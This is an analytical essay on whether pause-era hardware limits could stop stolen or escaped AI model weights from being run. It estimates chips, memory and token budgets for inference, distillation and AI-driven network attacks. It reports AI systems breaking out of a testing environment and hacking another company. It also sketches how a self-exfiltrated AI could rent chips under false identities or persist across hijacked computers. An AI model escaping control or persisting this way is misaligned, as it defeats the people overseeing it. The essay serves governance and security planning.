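# Can limits on computing hardware contain AI model weights that escape during a pause?

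## Why a pause on training does not contain a copied model

Model weights are the numbers that make up an AI model. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, converts text into numbers, combines them with its weights in a long series of multiplications and additions, and converts the result back into text. The largest models have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, which take up terabytes. A complete frontier model (one at the leading edge of capability) therefore fits on a few ordinary disks, and anyone who has a readable copy can run it.

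Training sets a model's weights. The developer starts with random weights, has the model predict an enormous amount of text piece by piece, and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve its predictions. Inference is running the finished model, whose weights no longer change, to produce an answer one token at a time. (A token is a fragment of a word; four tokens make about three words.) Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips for months, while inference needs only enough chips to hold one copy of the weights and process its users' requests.

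Someone who copies a model's weights avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model, which costs far less. In a report on protecting weights from theft, the research organisation RAND (2024) cited a reported $78 million for training GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and an estimate of less than half a cent for producing a thousand tokens. At half a cent per thousand, $78 million would pay for about 16 trillion tokens, or roughly 12 trillion words. Both cost figures are rough and a few years old, but no plausible correction would close a gap this large.

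According to RAND, someone who has copied a model's weights needs two more things to run it: computing power for inference, and the model's architecture, meaning the layout into which the weights fit. The architecture is hard to keep secret, and a thief might work it out from the weights. That leaves hardware as the last real obstacle to running the copied model, so a backstop, meaning a measure to limit harm after the protection of the weights has failed, has to act on hardware.

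### What a pause regime forbids

A pause regime is an agreement between states, with its monitoring and enforcement, that stops or caps the training of more capable AI models. None is in force. In November 2025, the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). MIRI is an American non-profit that expects superhuman AI, built with anything like present methods, to cause human extinction. The draft proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would keep the pause in place for as long as it takes to make superhuman AI safe, possibly decades.

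The draft sets its limits in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Training above 10^24 FLOP is illegal, training between 10^22 and 10^24 needs approval and monitoring, and anyone may train freely below 10^22. These limits are strict. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so both would be over the 10^24 limit.

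To check compliance, the coalition would find existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor their use. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Such a threshold is a registration limit. A declared data centre is a facility above the limit that has registered its chips and opened them to monitoring. Hidden capacity means chips above the limit that the coalition does not know about.

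The choice of 16 chips makes sense because so few would need about four years to perform 10^24 operations of training. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second at a precision common in training, and a well-run cluster gets perhaps half of that in practice. Sixteen chips therefore perform 16 × 5 × 10^14 = 8 × 10^15 operations per second, and take 1.25 × 10^8 seconds to reach 10^24 operations. A cluster that small would be hard to find, but four years is a long time to stay hidden. Reaching 10^22 operations takes only about two weeks, however, so a small hidden cluster could still do runs that should have had approval.

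If a copied model's weights fit on sixteen chips, the chips start producing output as soon as the software has loaded, so the same calculation is not reassuring about a finished model.

Scher and colleagues argue that the halt has to come before anyone trains a dangerous system. If a system that could do catastrophic harm through inference already exists, they write, governance must control inference as well as training. They say the same of any system that could automate much of AI research, since it might find algorithms efficient enough to make up for the missing hardware. Their framework concentrates on preventing training, and they note that "controls on inference would require more invasive measures".

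The concession deserves more attention than the draft gives it, because the draft deliberately keeps existing models in use. Monitors at a declared data centre must first distinguish inference on existing models, which is permitted, from the training of new ones. Running a stolen model would count as permitted inference. The plan therefore depends on the pause starting in time, and by 2026 this was harder to assume. Anthropic disclosed that someone had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", as CBS News reported in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Anthropic could detect this use and ban the accounts because the model ran on systems it oversaw, but nobody would be monitoring a stolen copy.

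### How weights get out

Escaped weights are a copy held by someone the regime has not authorised. Even an encrypted copy counts, because its holder may later find the key or a chip that contains it. Weights can escape through theft, a leak or deliberate publication, or because the model copies itself.

On theft, RAND is still the usual starting point. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, most of them from national security, the information security industry and the AI companies, and listed 38 ways of getting at weights, from unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. They sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", each of which includes the abilities of the classes below it:

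- **OC1**: amateurs.
- **OC2**: professionals looking for an easy opportunity.
- **OC3**: criminal syndicates and insiders. RAND's examples include hackers, disgruntled employees and terrorists.
- **OC4**: the ordinary operations of the leading state cyber agencies.
- **OC5**: the top-priority operations of the most capable of those agencies.

Eight of the 38 methods are probably beyond attackers at OC1 to OC3 but within reach of those at OC4 or OC5. The experts agreed fairly well about what the weaker attackers can do, but much less about what states can do.

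RAND also defined five security levels, each meant to stop the attacker class of the same number. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below level 3, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The claim comes from two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it. If it is right, the two companies can just about keep out organised crime, but a state determined to steal their weights probably can. The size of the files helps defenders somewhat, because terabytes leaving a network are easier to notice than a short document.

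RAND has since extended this work to the methods and design ideas that improve AI systems. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) keeps the five attacker classes and counts 44 lines of attack on these ideas. A few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give one away. Such leaks could indirectly weaken hardware limits as a backstop, because a thief who also knows the developer's methods may get more out of each chip. Another RAND report looks at how the American government could get companies to adopt security standards, drawing on the nuclear, chemical and health care industries.

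By 2024, RAND had identified one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. It cites press reports on a language model from Meta in March 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Deliberate publication is far more common and makes copies just as hard to control.

Self-copying is the least familiar route. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI systems had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into another AI company, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*. The company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others to download. A self-copying model would have to do both of these things, and also reach its own weights, move them out of the developer's storage and find chips to run on. No frontier model has been publicly confirmed to have done all of this,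 but after the July 2026 disclosure it would be odd to leave the possibility out of a design.

### Theft and distillation

As of late 2026, there also appears to be no publicly confirmed theft of a closed frontier model's weights by an outside attacker. This offers limited reassurance, because many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most intrusions by such attackers go undiscovered for years.

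The American government's detailed allegations concern distillation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, defines this as training one model on another's outputs so that it learns to replicate the other's abilities. The distiller needs a great many answers from the original model, which anyone can buy through an ordinary account, but does not need access to its weights.

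In September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling US companies' models at industrial scale. According to NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the six have extracted billions of tokens over millions of requests since at least late 2024, using the developers' own paid interfaces, cloud providers and a grey market of intermediaries that disguise where requests come from. The agencies say DeepSeek used GPT-5, among other models, to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after both had first appeared, so the claim can apply at most to later versions. The White House had made a similar complaint in April, when its technology adviser Michael Kratsios said that such campaigns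 let foreign firms release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost, as Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

RAND counts distillation among its 38 methods, and a developer may feel much the same loss from it as from theft of the weights. The two are very different under a pause, because a distiller still has to train a model. The FLOP limits apply to that training run, and inspectors who can catch other illegal runs can catch it too. Someone who steals the weights already has a trained model, so there is no training run to limit or detect.

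The defences differ too. The agencies' recommendations, summarised in Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), include watching for accounts that run around the clock, moving suspects to a weaker model without telling them and subtly altering the answers. All of these require the developer to control access to the model. Someone with the weights can question the model without limit and use its answers to train a smaller one that needs fewer chips. The Frontier Model Forum says such a transfer loses minimal performance. Training the smaller model might even fall below the 10^22 limit, in which case no rule in the MIRI draft would require anyone to report it.

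### What open models have already given away

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. Users can remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. RAND concludes that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public. For the same reason, a backstop can protect only the capability gap, which is what the best closed models can do and the best open ones cannot. Limits on the use of stolen weights do not stop a fraudster whose scheme works with a free download, because he has no reason to want stolen weights.

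Developers of open-weight models describe their gap with the top closed models in 2026 as small and uneven. Moonshot says that Kimi K3, its most powerful open-weight model, still trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI but beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch, CBS News reported. Moonshot chose its own comparisons, so they probably favor its model. The best proxy for the gap in months is an estimate by Scher and colleagues, made in late 2025, that the nearest Chinese company would need around six months to catch up if the United States paused alone. Since Chinese developers have embraced open weights, six months is a fair first guess at how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones overall. The lag could well be longer in the fields that matter most here, such as hacking and biology. Distillation shortens the lag, and the NSA, CISA and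 FBI say that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

A pause on training makes escaped weights more valuable to whoever holds them, because it extends their lead over open models from months to years. Without a pause, that lead would last about half a year, which is probably too short to justify a treaty mechanism. If no one may train above 10^24 FLOP, new open models can catch up only through better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Suppose, for illustration, that the stolen model took 10^26 FLOP to train, a hundred times the legal limit. At the historical rate, legal training would need a little over four years to match it (3^4.2 ≈ 100), and longer if the draft's restrictions on research work. Open models that already exist above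 the limit would shorten the wait for some uses.

### Four users, four meanings of "at scale"

Whether hardware limits can stop an escaped model from being useful depends on who has it. A reasonable test of usefulness is whether the model lets its holder do something that the best open model would not, at the volume the holder's purpose requires. That volume differs enormously among the four kinds of holder that a designer has to plan for.

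A small criminal group has perhaps a dozen people and a few hundred thousand to a few million dollars. It falls in RAND's OC3 class at best, so it is more likely to buy or download leaked weights than to steal them from a well-guarded laboratory. Fraud or extortion at scale would take a few copies of the model running day and night. Help with a pathogen could take one copy and a few days of questions, so hardware limits would have to deny the group even a very small amount of computing. The MIRI draft would let the group own 16 H100s without telling anyone.

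A state outside the agreement has its own data centres, admits no inspectors and has no need to hide. It would want to run thousands of copies of the model at once for cyber operations, weapons research or faster AI development. It is limited by the number of chips it can get. For such states, the draft relies on export controls and, if those fail, on sanctions and harsher measures.

A state that cheats from inside the agreement may want the same things, but it has to hide what it is doing. It can run the stolen model on hidden capacity, or in a declared data centre under the guise of permitted inference. For this user, running the model at scale means running it as much as it can without getting caught. Scher and colleagues name covert state projects and countries outside the agreement as threats to their plan, although they are thinking of states building new systems rather than using old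 ones.

An AI system acting for itself owns no building and has no bank account in its own name, so it has to rent chips under a false identity, break into other people's machines, or persuade people to host it. It needs only one running copy to persist. It operates at scale once it has an income that pays for its chips and copies in so many places that shutting down any one of them makes little difference. Unlike the other three, it cannot store the weights and wait for better hardware unless another copy or a person can restart it.

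## Estimating the hardware needed to run a stolen model

How much any of these four holders can do with a stolen model depends on how many chips each running copy needs and how fast it generates text. Both can be estimated with a short calculation from the number of parameters (another word for weights), the bytes each parameter takes up, the share of parameters used for each token, and the speed at which the chips read their memory. Closed developers do not publish the sizes of their models, so it is easiest to do the calculation for an open model and then scale it up.

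Mistral Large 4 is a good model to use for this estimate because its weights are public. The French company Mistral published them on 29 October 2026, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Mistral AI's own page, *Mistral Large 4* (2026), lists 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 52 billion are active, or used to produce any one token. Large 4 is a mixture of experts, a design that divides much of a model into specialised parts. It has 128 experts, and each token uses four of them plus one that every token shares. The four change from token to token, so all 1.05 trillion parameters have to sit in memory even though the model uses only about a twentieth of them at a time.

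A speed calculated from a chip's specifications is an upper limit, because real systems lose time in ways the calculation leaves out. Speeds measured on real hardware are usually less than half that limit.

### Memory for the weights and the conversation

A model with 1.05 trillion weights takes up 1,050 GB at 8 bits (one byte) per weight. An H100 has 80 GB of fast memory, so the model fits on 16 of them (1,280 GB) but not on eight (640 GB), the usual number in one server.

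Mistral's advice for its previous model is consistent with this rule. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* recommends a single server of H200s or B200s, newer Nvidia chips with more memory, for the 8-bit version of the 675-billion-parameter model. For a server of H100s, it offers only a 4-bit version, because the 8-bit weights take up 675 GB, slightly more than the server's 640 GB of memory.

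Loading Large 4 onto 16 H100s leaves 230 GB of memory for the model's working context. The model stores intermediate results for every token in a conversation so that it does not have to recompute them for each new token. The size of this store varies a lot between designs. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese open model, has 61 layers (the successive stages each token passes through) and stores 576 numbers per token in each layer. At two bytes per number, *KV-LTM* (2026) calculates a total of 61 × 576 × 2 = 70,272 bytes per token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), by the model's developer, compares this with 327 KB per token for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 KB for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

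If Large 4 needs as little memory per token of context as DeepSeek-V3, the spare 230 GB holds about 3.3 million tokens, enough for 256 conversations of nearly 13,000 tokens each. An AI agent working through a long task might fill 128,000 tokens, which take about 9 GB, so only 25 such agents would fit. With Llama's design, a context of that length takes 66 GB, according to *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026), so only three would fit. Storing the context at 8 bits instead of 16 doubles the number of tokens, conversations and agents that fit. The serving software also uses some of the spare memory, so the actual numbers would be slightly lower.

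### Why reading memory sets the speed

To produce a token, a chip has to move the weights from its memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. Its memory bandwidth is the rate at which it can do this, about 3.35 TB per second for an H100. Sixteen H100s together can read about 53.6 TB per second.

Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, sets out the basic formula. Each step, which adds one token to every conversation under way, takes at least as long as the slower of two jobs:

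- **Reading:** bytes of weights ÷ memory bandwidth
- **Arithmetic:** 2 × parameters × number of conversations ÷ operations per second

The formula has a factor of 2 because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Erdil gives the formula for a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. For a mixture-of-experts model, only the active parameters count toward the arithmetic.

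When Large 4 handles a single conversation, the chips read only its 52 billion active parameters for each token, which takes 16 H100s about a thousandth of a second. The chips must also swap partial results several times in every layer. On Erdil's approximations, and assuming 61 layers, this adds 61 × 4 × 6 millionths of a second, or about 1.5 thousandths. Together, these delays limit output to roughly 400 tokens a second.

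Serving one conversation at a time wastes most of the hardware's capacity, though, because the chips can read a weight once and use it for many conversations. With 256 conversations, each choosing four experts out of 128, the chance that a given expert goes unused in a step is (124/128)^256, or about 0.03%, if the choices are evenly spread. The chips therefore have to read almost the whole model at each step. That takes 1,050 ÷ 53,600 = 0.0196 seconds, which allows about 51 steps a second. Each step produces 256 tokens, so the maximum is about 13,000 tokens a second.

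Long conversations lower this ceiling somewhat, because the chips also have to read the stored context. If the 256 conversations fill the memory, the chips read all 1,280 GB at each step, and the ceiling falls to about 10,700 tokens per second.

Arithmetic speed hardly limits inference at this scale. The model needs two operations per token for each of its 52 billion active parameters, or 104 billion in total, so running at the ceiling of 13,000 tokens a second takes about 1.4 × 10^15 operations a second. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists 16 H100s at 31.68 × 10^15 operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, so inference would use about 4% of their arithmetic capacity. To use all of it, the chips would need to handle some 6,000 conversations at once, and their memory has room for only about 550 tokens of context for each.

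The H100-equivalent is an awkward unit for limits meant to stop a thief from running a stolen model, because it measures arithmetic performance. How much memory a chip has and how fast it can read that memory should matter much more to the thief.

### How close real systems come

Erdil compared a version of this model that includes network delays to the speeds commercial providers reached with two of Meta's Llama models. Their speeds appeared to be within a factor of two of the maximum.

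*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training models by reinforcement learning, gives speeds for 8-bit models on a single H100. A dense model with 14 billion parameters generated about 97 tokens a second, and one with 32 billion about 46. These appear to be speeds for one conversation at a time. If so, memory bandwidth limits the two models to about 240 and 105 tokens a second, and both reached a little over 40% of their limit. A mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters generated 155 tokens a second, only about 14% of its limit, because fixed delays take up a larger share of the time per token when the chip reads fewer weights.

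At 40% of the ceiling, 16 H100s running Large 4 would produce around 5,000 tokens a second, or 20 for each of 256 conversations. NVIDIA's claims about its GB200 system allow a rough check. The company says the system serves Mistral Large 3 at more than 5 million tokens a second per megawatt, with each user receiving 40 a second, and that this is up to ten times better than the H200. If the tenfold figure applies at that same point, the H200 produces about 500,000 tokens a second per megawatt. At an assumed 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling, that is 700 tokens a second per chip, or 11,200 for 16 H200s. Large 3 is smaller than Large 4, and the H200 reads its memory faster than the H100. Correcting for both reduces the figure to about 5,000. The close agreement is partly luck, but it suggests that the estimate is roughly right for ordinary conversations.

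Agents generate fewer tokens per second than chat on the same hardware, because they read long files and tool outputs between short bursts of writing, and this reading takes up chip time. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-3-Super* reports 1,388 output tokens a second per B200 on an agentic workload, for a model with only 12 billion active parameters. Scaled crudely to Large 4's active parameters and to the older chip, this is roughly 1,000 tokens a second on 16 H100s. So 5,000 tokens a second is a fair estimate for chat, and agents with long inputs would generate perhaps a fifth of that.

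### A model of 5 trillion parameters

A closed frontier model may be several times larger than Large 4, as the largest open models already are. According to the software company Pinggy, the official 4-bit file of Moonshot's Kimi K3 is 1.56 TB, which implies somewhat under 3 trillion parameters. Five trillion parameters is a reasonable round number for a hypothetical stolen model. About 250 billion of them would be active if the share is the same as in Large 4.

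At 8 bits the weights take up 5,000 GB. Holding them requires 63 H100s, and using 80 leaves 1,400 GB for context. Together, 80 chips read 268 TB per second, so they can read all the weights in about 0.019 seconds, which allows 54 steps a second. With 256 conversations, they can generate at most nearly 14,000 tokens a second, about the same as for Large 4 on 16 chips. A model five times the size needs five times as many chips but can run as fast.

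Whether a cluster with the computing power of 16 H100s is large enough for a model like this depends on the chips. One of several clusters that Rahman lists as just under 16 H100-equivalents consists of 50 A100s, from Nvidia's previous generation. An A100 has less than a third of an H100's computing power but the same 80 GB of memory, so the 50 chips hold 4,000 GB in total. They cost about $350,000 before servers and cabling.

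If 4-bit storage shrinks the 5-trillion-parameter model in the same proportion as it shrinks Large 4, the weights take up about 2,900 GB and fit on the 50 A100s with 1,100 GB to spare. Together, the older chips read about 100 TB per second, nearly twice as much as 16 H100s, which limits them to almost 9,000 tokens a second for 256 conversations. A limit only on computing power would allow a cluster that can run a model several times larger than any that fits on 16 H100s at the same precision.

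### Why training takes so much more

Measured training speeds suggest that 16 H100s would need more than the four years estimated earlier to reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 operations. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports 368 trillion useful operations a second per chip when training DeepSeek-V3 on 1,024 H100s. At that rate, 16 chips would perform 5.9 × 10^15 operations a second and reach 10^24 in about 1.7 × 10^8 seconds, or 5.4 years.

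Rahman is more optimistic about small clusters. In his simulation, two groups of 16 H100s connected by ordinary internet pass 10^24 operations within 740 days. This implies about 800 trillion operations a second per chip, more than double the speed measured in the Megatron Core benchmark. At that speed, a single group would need two and a half years. Whichever speed is right, one group of 16 chips could run a stolen model the day its holder loads it.

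Training takes about 6 operations per active parameter for each token, against 2 for inference. This threefold difference explains very little of the gap between the computation needed to train a model and to run it, which comes mostly from the number of tokens. For a model with 52 billion active parameters, 10^24 operations are enough to train on about 3.2 trillion tokens, and the developer has to train on most of them before the model is very useful.

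Running a model also takes less memory than training it. During training, the chips have to hold each weight at higher precision, along with the pending correction to it and a record of earlier corrections. The largest model that Rahman's simulation trains on a group of 16 H100s has 91 billion parameters, which comes to 14 bytes of memory per parameter. The same memory can hold a model more than eleven times larger if the owner only runs it.

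Large 4 takes far fewer chips to run than it took to train. Lautier reports in *Mistral Large 4* that Mistral trained the model on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips and specifies four B200s or B300s for running the 4-bit version. Erdil notes that commercial developers' total spending on inference can match or exceed the cost of training. But that spending covers serving millions of customers, whom a thief does not have.

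### How many copies fit on a given number of chips

In the table, a copy is one set of weights loaded onto chips, and it serves 256 conversations at once. An AI agent working on a task counts as one conversation, so a single copy can run 256 agents if their contexts fit in memory. All the figures are calculated, assuming 8-bit weights, 16 H100s per copy of Large 4, 80 per copy of the 5-trillion-parameter model, and speeds at 40% of the ceiling.

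| H100-equivalents | Copies of Large 4 | Conversations | Tokens per second, ceiling | Tokens per second, likely | Copies of the 5-trillion model | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 256 | 13,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 62 | 16,000 | 810,000 | 310,000 | 12 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 625 | 160,000 | 8.1 million | 3.1 million | 125 | 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 6,250 | 1.6 million | 81 million | 31 million | 1,250 | 320,000 |

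The lower rows probably understate what a large operator could do, because someone with thousands of chips would not arrange them in separate groups of 16. If 64 H100s are split into four such groups, each group stores its own copy of the weights, and together they have room for about 1,000 conversations of 13,000 tokens. If the operator instead spreads one copy across all 64, 4,070 GB are left for context, enough for about 4,500 conversations. The chips still read their full memory in the same 0.024 seconds, so the ceiling on output also rises more than fourfold. Traffic between the chips reduces the gain, and the operator needs fast connections and good software to get the rest. Even so, a state with a well-equipped data centre would get more output from each chip than a criminal group with two servers.

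### Storing each weight in fewer bits

Quantisation means storing the weights with fewer bits each. The official 4-bit version of Large 4 takes up about 610 GB, according to Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026). This is more than half of 1,050 because 4-bit formats also store scaling factors and usually leave some parts of the model at higher precision. The 4-bit version would barely fit on eight H100s, with 30 GB left for context. The four B200s that Mistral asks for equal about nine H100-equivalents.

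The loss of quality at 4 bits seems to be small, with exceptions. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512-NVFP4* reports that the 4-bit version performs worse on contexts longer than 64,000 tokens and slightly worse on images, and recommends the 8-bit weights for long contexts. The long-context drop would matter more to someone running agents on large codebases than to someone asking short questions. Some developers now release their models in 4-bit form, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120B and Moonshot with Kimi K3. Anyone who steals such a model gets the small version with no further loss of quality.

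Whether a model runs faster at 4 bits than at 8 depends on the chip. Mistral says that H100s run the 4-bit version of Large 3 no faster than the 8-bit version, although the 4-bit version uses less memory. B200s have circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, and on eight of them the cloud company Vultr measured about 124,000 tokens a second at 4 bits and 75,000 at 8 bits. Vultr's test model was small enough for each chip to hold a complete 4-bit copy, so the ratio of 1.65 is useful here, but the totals don't show how fast Large 4 would run.

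Volunteers have compressed Large 4 below 4 bits, to about 300 GB at 2 bits and 233 GB at 1 bit, but Lautier found no public measurement of how this affects the quality of its answers. A thief who compressed a stolen frontier model this far could easily damage it so badly that it works less well than a free model at 4 bits.

### Distilling the model into a smaller one

Distilling a stolen model into a smaller one takes little hardware. Suppose the holder has the stolen model write a billion tokens of worked answers in one field. At 5,000 tokens a second, 16 H100s need 2.3 days. Training an existing open model with 32 billion parameters on those answers takes 6 × 32 billion × 1 billion = 1.9 × 10^20 operations, or about nine hours on the same chips at the speed measured in the Megatron Core benchmark. The whole job takes less than three days, and the training run is about a fiftieth of the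 MIRI draft's limit of 10^22 operations.

The resulting model runs on one H100. Calculating how much of the original's ability it keeps is much harder. It has about a thirtieth of Large 4's parameters, so it cannot store all of the same knowledge. The industry's claims of minimal loss are probably most accurate for narrow skills.

Small models can be surprisingly good. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that in August 2025, gpt-oss-120B replaced dense 70-billion-parameter models as the best that a high-end Apple laptop could run. The score on a general index of ability rose from 14 to 33. Speed rose from between 8 and 12 tokens a second to between 40 and 60, because the new model has only 5.1 billion active parameters. OpenAI designed and trained gpt-oss from the start, so these results do not measure distillation, but they do show how much ability a developer can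 fit into a laptop.

### Ordinary memory and consumer machines

Data-centre AI chips are expensive largely because of their fast memory. A model will also run from slower memory if there is enough to hold it. Mixture-of-experts models slow down the least because they read only their active parameters for each token.

An ordinary server with no AI chips can hold Large 4. A recent two-processor machine can have well over 1 TB of memory and read it at roughly 0.9 TB per second at best. For one conversation at 8 bits, it has to read 52 GB per token, which limits it to about 17 tokens a second. At 40% of that limit, it would generate about seven tokens, or five words, a second. These speeds are calculated, not measured. Companies commonly own such servers, and a plan for counting AI chips would miss them.

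In March 2025, Hardware Corner ran DeepSeek-V3 at 4 bits on a Mac Studio, an Apple desktop computer, with an M3 Ultra processor and 512 GB of memory. The model generated 6.2 tokens a second, and it took almost 15 minutes to process a prompt of 8,000 tokens before generating anything. A model processes all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, so the speed of this stage depends on how fast the hardware does arithmetic, and such machines are slow at it. Sixteen H100s running Large 4 at their measured training speed would process a prompt of that length in about 0.14 seconds.

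By November 2026 the same type of Mac could run Large 4. Spider's Web reports about 15 tokens per second on a single M3 Ultra, a speed that Hugging Face's team confirmed. No Mac has enough memory for the official 4-bit version, so this must have been a more heavily compressed version, which may have reduced its quality. If it was the 298 GB file, the machine had to read about 15 GB per token, so its memory bandwidth of 819 GB per second would limit it to about 55 tokens per second. Apple's newer M5 Ultra, which went on sale in August 2026, also has at most 512 GB of memory but reads 1.2 TB per second.

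One such Mac generates about 1.3 million tokens a day, so it would take more than 300 of them to match 16 H100s that together generate 5,000 tokens a second. One Mac's output would be too little for a business with many customers, but it might be enough for a few people working on a single project.

Linking machines gets around the limit on memory. *MiMo-V2.5-NVFP4 on 2x Spark Cluster*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum, explains how to run a 4-bit model across two of the company's small desktop computers. The post reports that the setup handles two conversations reasonably well at short and medium lengths, but that the delay increases greatly once both grow very long. Each desktop has 128 GB, so Large 4 at 4 bits would need five of them for the weights alone and six to run comfortably.

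The model's speed depends heavily on the connection between the machines. If the owner splits every layer across all of them, they have to exchange results about four times per layer. Rahman assumes a delay of 100 milliseconds between sites on the ordinary internet. At that delay, the 244 exchanges needed for a 61-layer model take 24 seconds per token, which is too slow to be useful. The owner can instead give each machine a block of whole layers and have it pass its result to the next. With six machines in six different houses, a token then spends 0.6 seconds in transit, and the model generates fewer than two tokens a second in each conversation. Each machine can work on other conversations while it waits, so the group's total output can be far higher. An AI system that has broken into a handful of well-equipped computers could keep itself running this way, though a single long task would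 take it many times longer than on one rack of H100s.

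## How much computing harmful use takes, and how that changes

Sixteen H100s can run a stolen model the size of Mistral Large 4 and generate perhaps 1,000 tokens a second when the model works as an agent. Whether that is enough to do serious harm depends on how many tokens the harm takes. Nobody publishes token counts for real attacks, but testers publish them for simulated ones, and these counts can serve as a rough unit for measuring how much computing other uses take.

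### The computing behind one network attack

AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May 2026, AISI reported that a later version succeeded in 6 of 10. According to The Decoder, the testers allowed 100 million tokens per attempt, and performance was still rising at that limit.

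Most of those 100 million tokens take very little computation to process. An agent works in turns, and at each turn its software sends the model the whole transcript so far, so the same text is counted repeatedly. The chips have already stored their intermediate results for the earlier text and only have to read them back. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that for coding agents running on Kimi K3, 90% to 94% of tokens were repeated input, 3% to 7% were new input, and only about 3% were output. *The Harness Effect* (2026) cites a higher ratio of input to output tokens for agents in commercial use, about 100 to 1.

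If the network attack has a similar make-up, one attempt produces about 3 million tokens of output. At 1,000 tokens a second, that takes 50 minutes of the 16 chips' time. In practice the chips would run about 25 agents at once, so each attempt would take most of a day, and the chips would complete about 29 attempts a day. *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* (Bowley, 2026) gives figures from AISI's paper that fit these estimates reasonably well. The best attempt by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, took around 10 hours and cost about $80.

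An attacker with fewer chips can use fewer tokens per attempt with a surprisingly small drop in success rate. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests on smaller hacking tasks, run alongside the security company Irregular, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. As an illustration, AISI says that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That is 25 percentage points over 4.6 doublings, so halving the attacker's tokens would lower the success rate by about 5 points. A smaller budget matters more on the hardest tasks, since the models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million.

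A larger budget isn't always more efficient, either. AISI and Irregular also calculated the cost per success, meaning the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It falls at first as the budget grows, then rises once the extra tokens mostly go to attempts that have already gone wrong. A sensible attacker would stop an attempt near the budget where the cost per success is lowest and start a new one. These results concern hacking, and AISI notes that they may not apply to all software engineering.

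### What each of the four users would need

For a small criminal group, 16 H100s are plenty. At a success rate between 3 in 10 and 6 in 10, 29 attempts a day would produce 9 to 17 takeovers of a network like AISI's. Real companies may be harder to break into, and some have staff who notice intruders. But even at a tenth of that rate, a dozen criminals would have trouble negotiating ransoms as fast as the model broke into companies.

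Help with a pathogen would probably take even less computing. No published token count exists for this, but if the group asked for 200 long answers a day, at 5,000 tokens each, it would need a million tokens a day. A single Mac Studio running a compressed Large 4 could generate that many in under a day.

An AI system acting for itself needs enough work to pay for its chips. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that leading models complete tasks for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, on tasks long enough that the models fail half the time. At that rate, an AI system that charged a tenth of the human price would take in about three times its computing costs. The estimate leaves out the harder work of finding customers and getting paid under a false identity.

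A member state that cheats on the agreement would want a sustained campaign of, say, 1,000 attempted attacks a day on foreign networks. That would take 35 groups of 16 H100 chips, or about 560 chips in total. If the stolen model has 5 trillion parameters, the campaign would take about 2,800. Hiding that many chips would mean concealing a medium-sized data centre or scattering them over dozens of sites.

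The same figures give a very rough estimate for AI research. If every successful attempt does 20 hours of human work, 16 H100s do as much work in a week as 30 to 60 people working 40 hours each. Matching the working hours of 1,000 researchers would then take 260 to 530 H100s. This is a minimum, because research also needs chips for experiments and it is often unclear whether a result is any good. Models may also not be capable of the work. In October 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI concluded that AI could "not yet" automate AI research.

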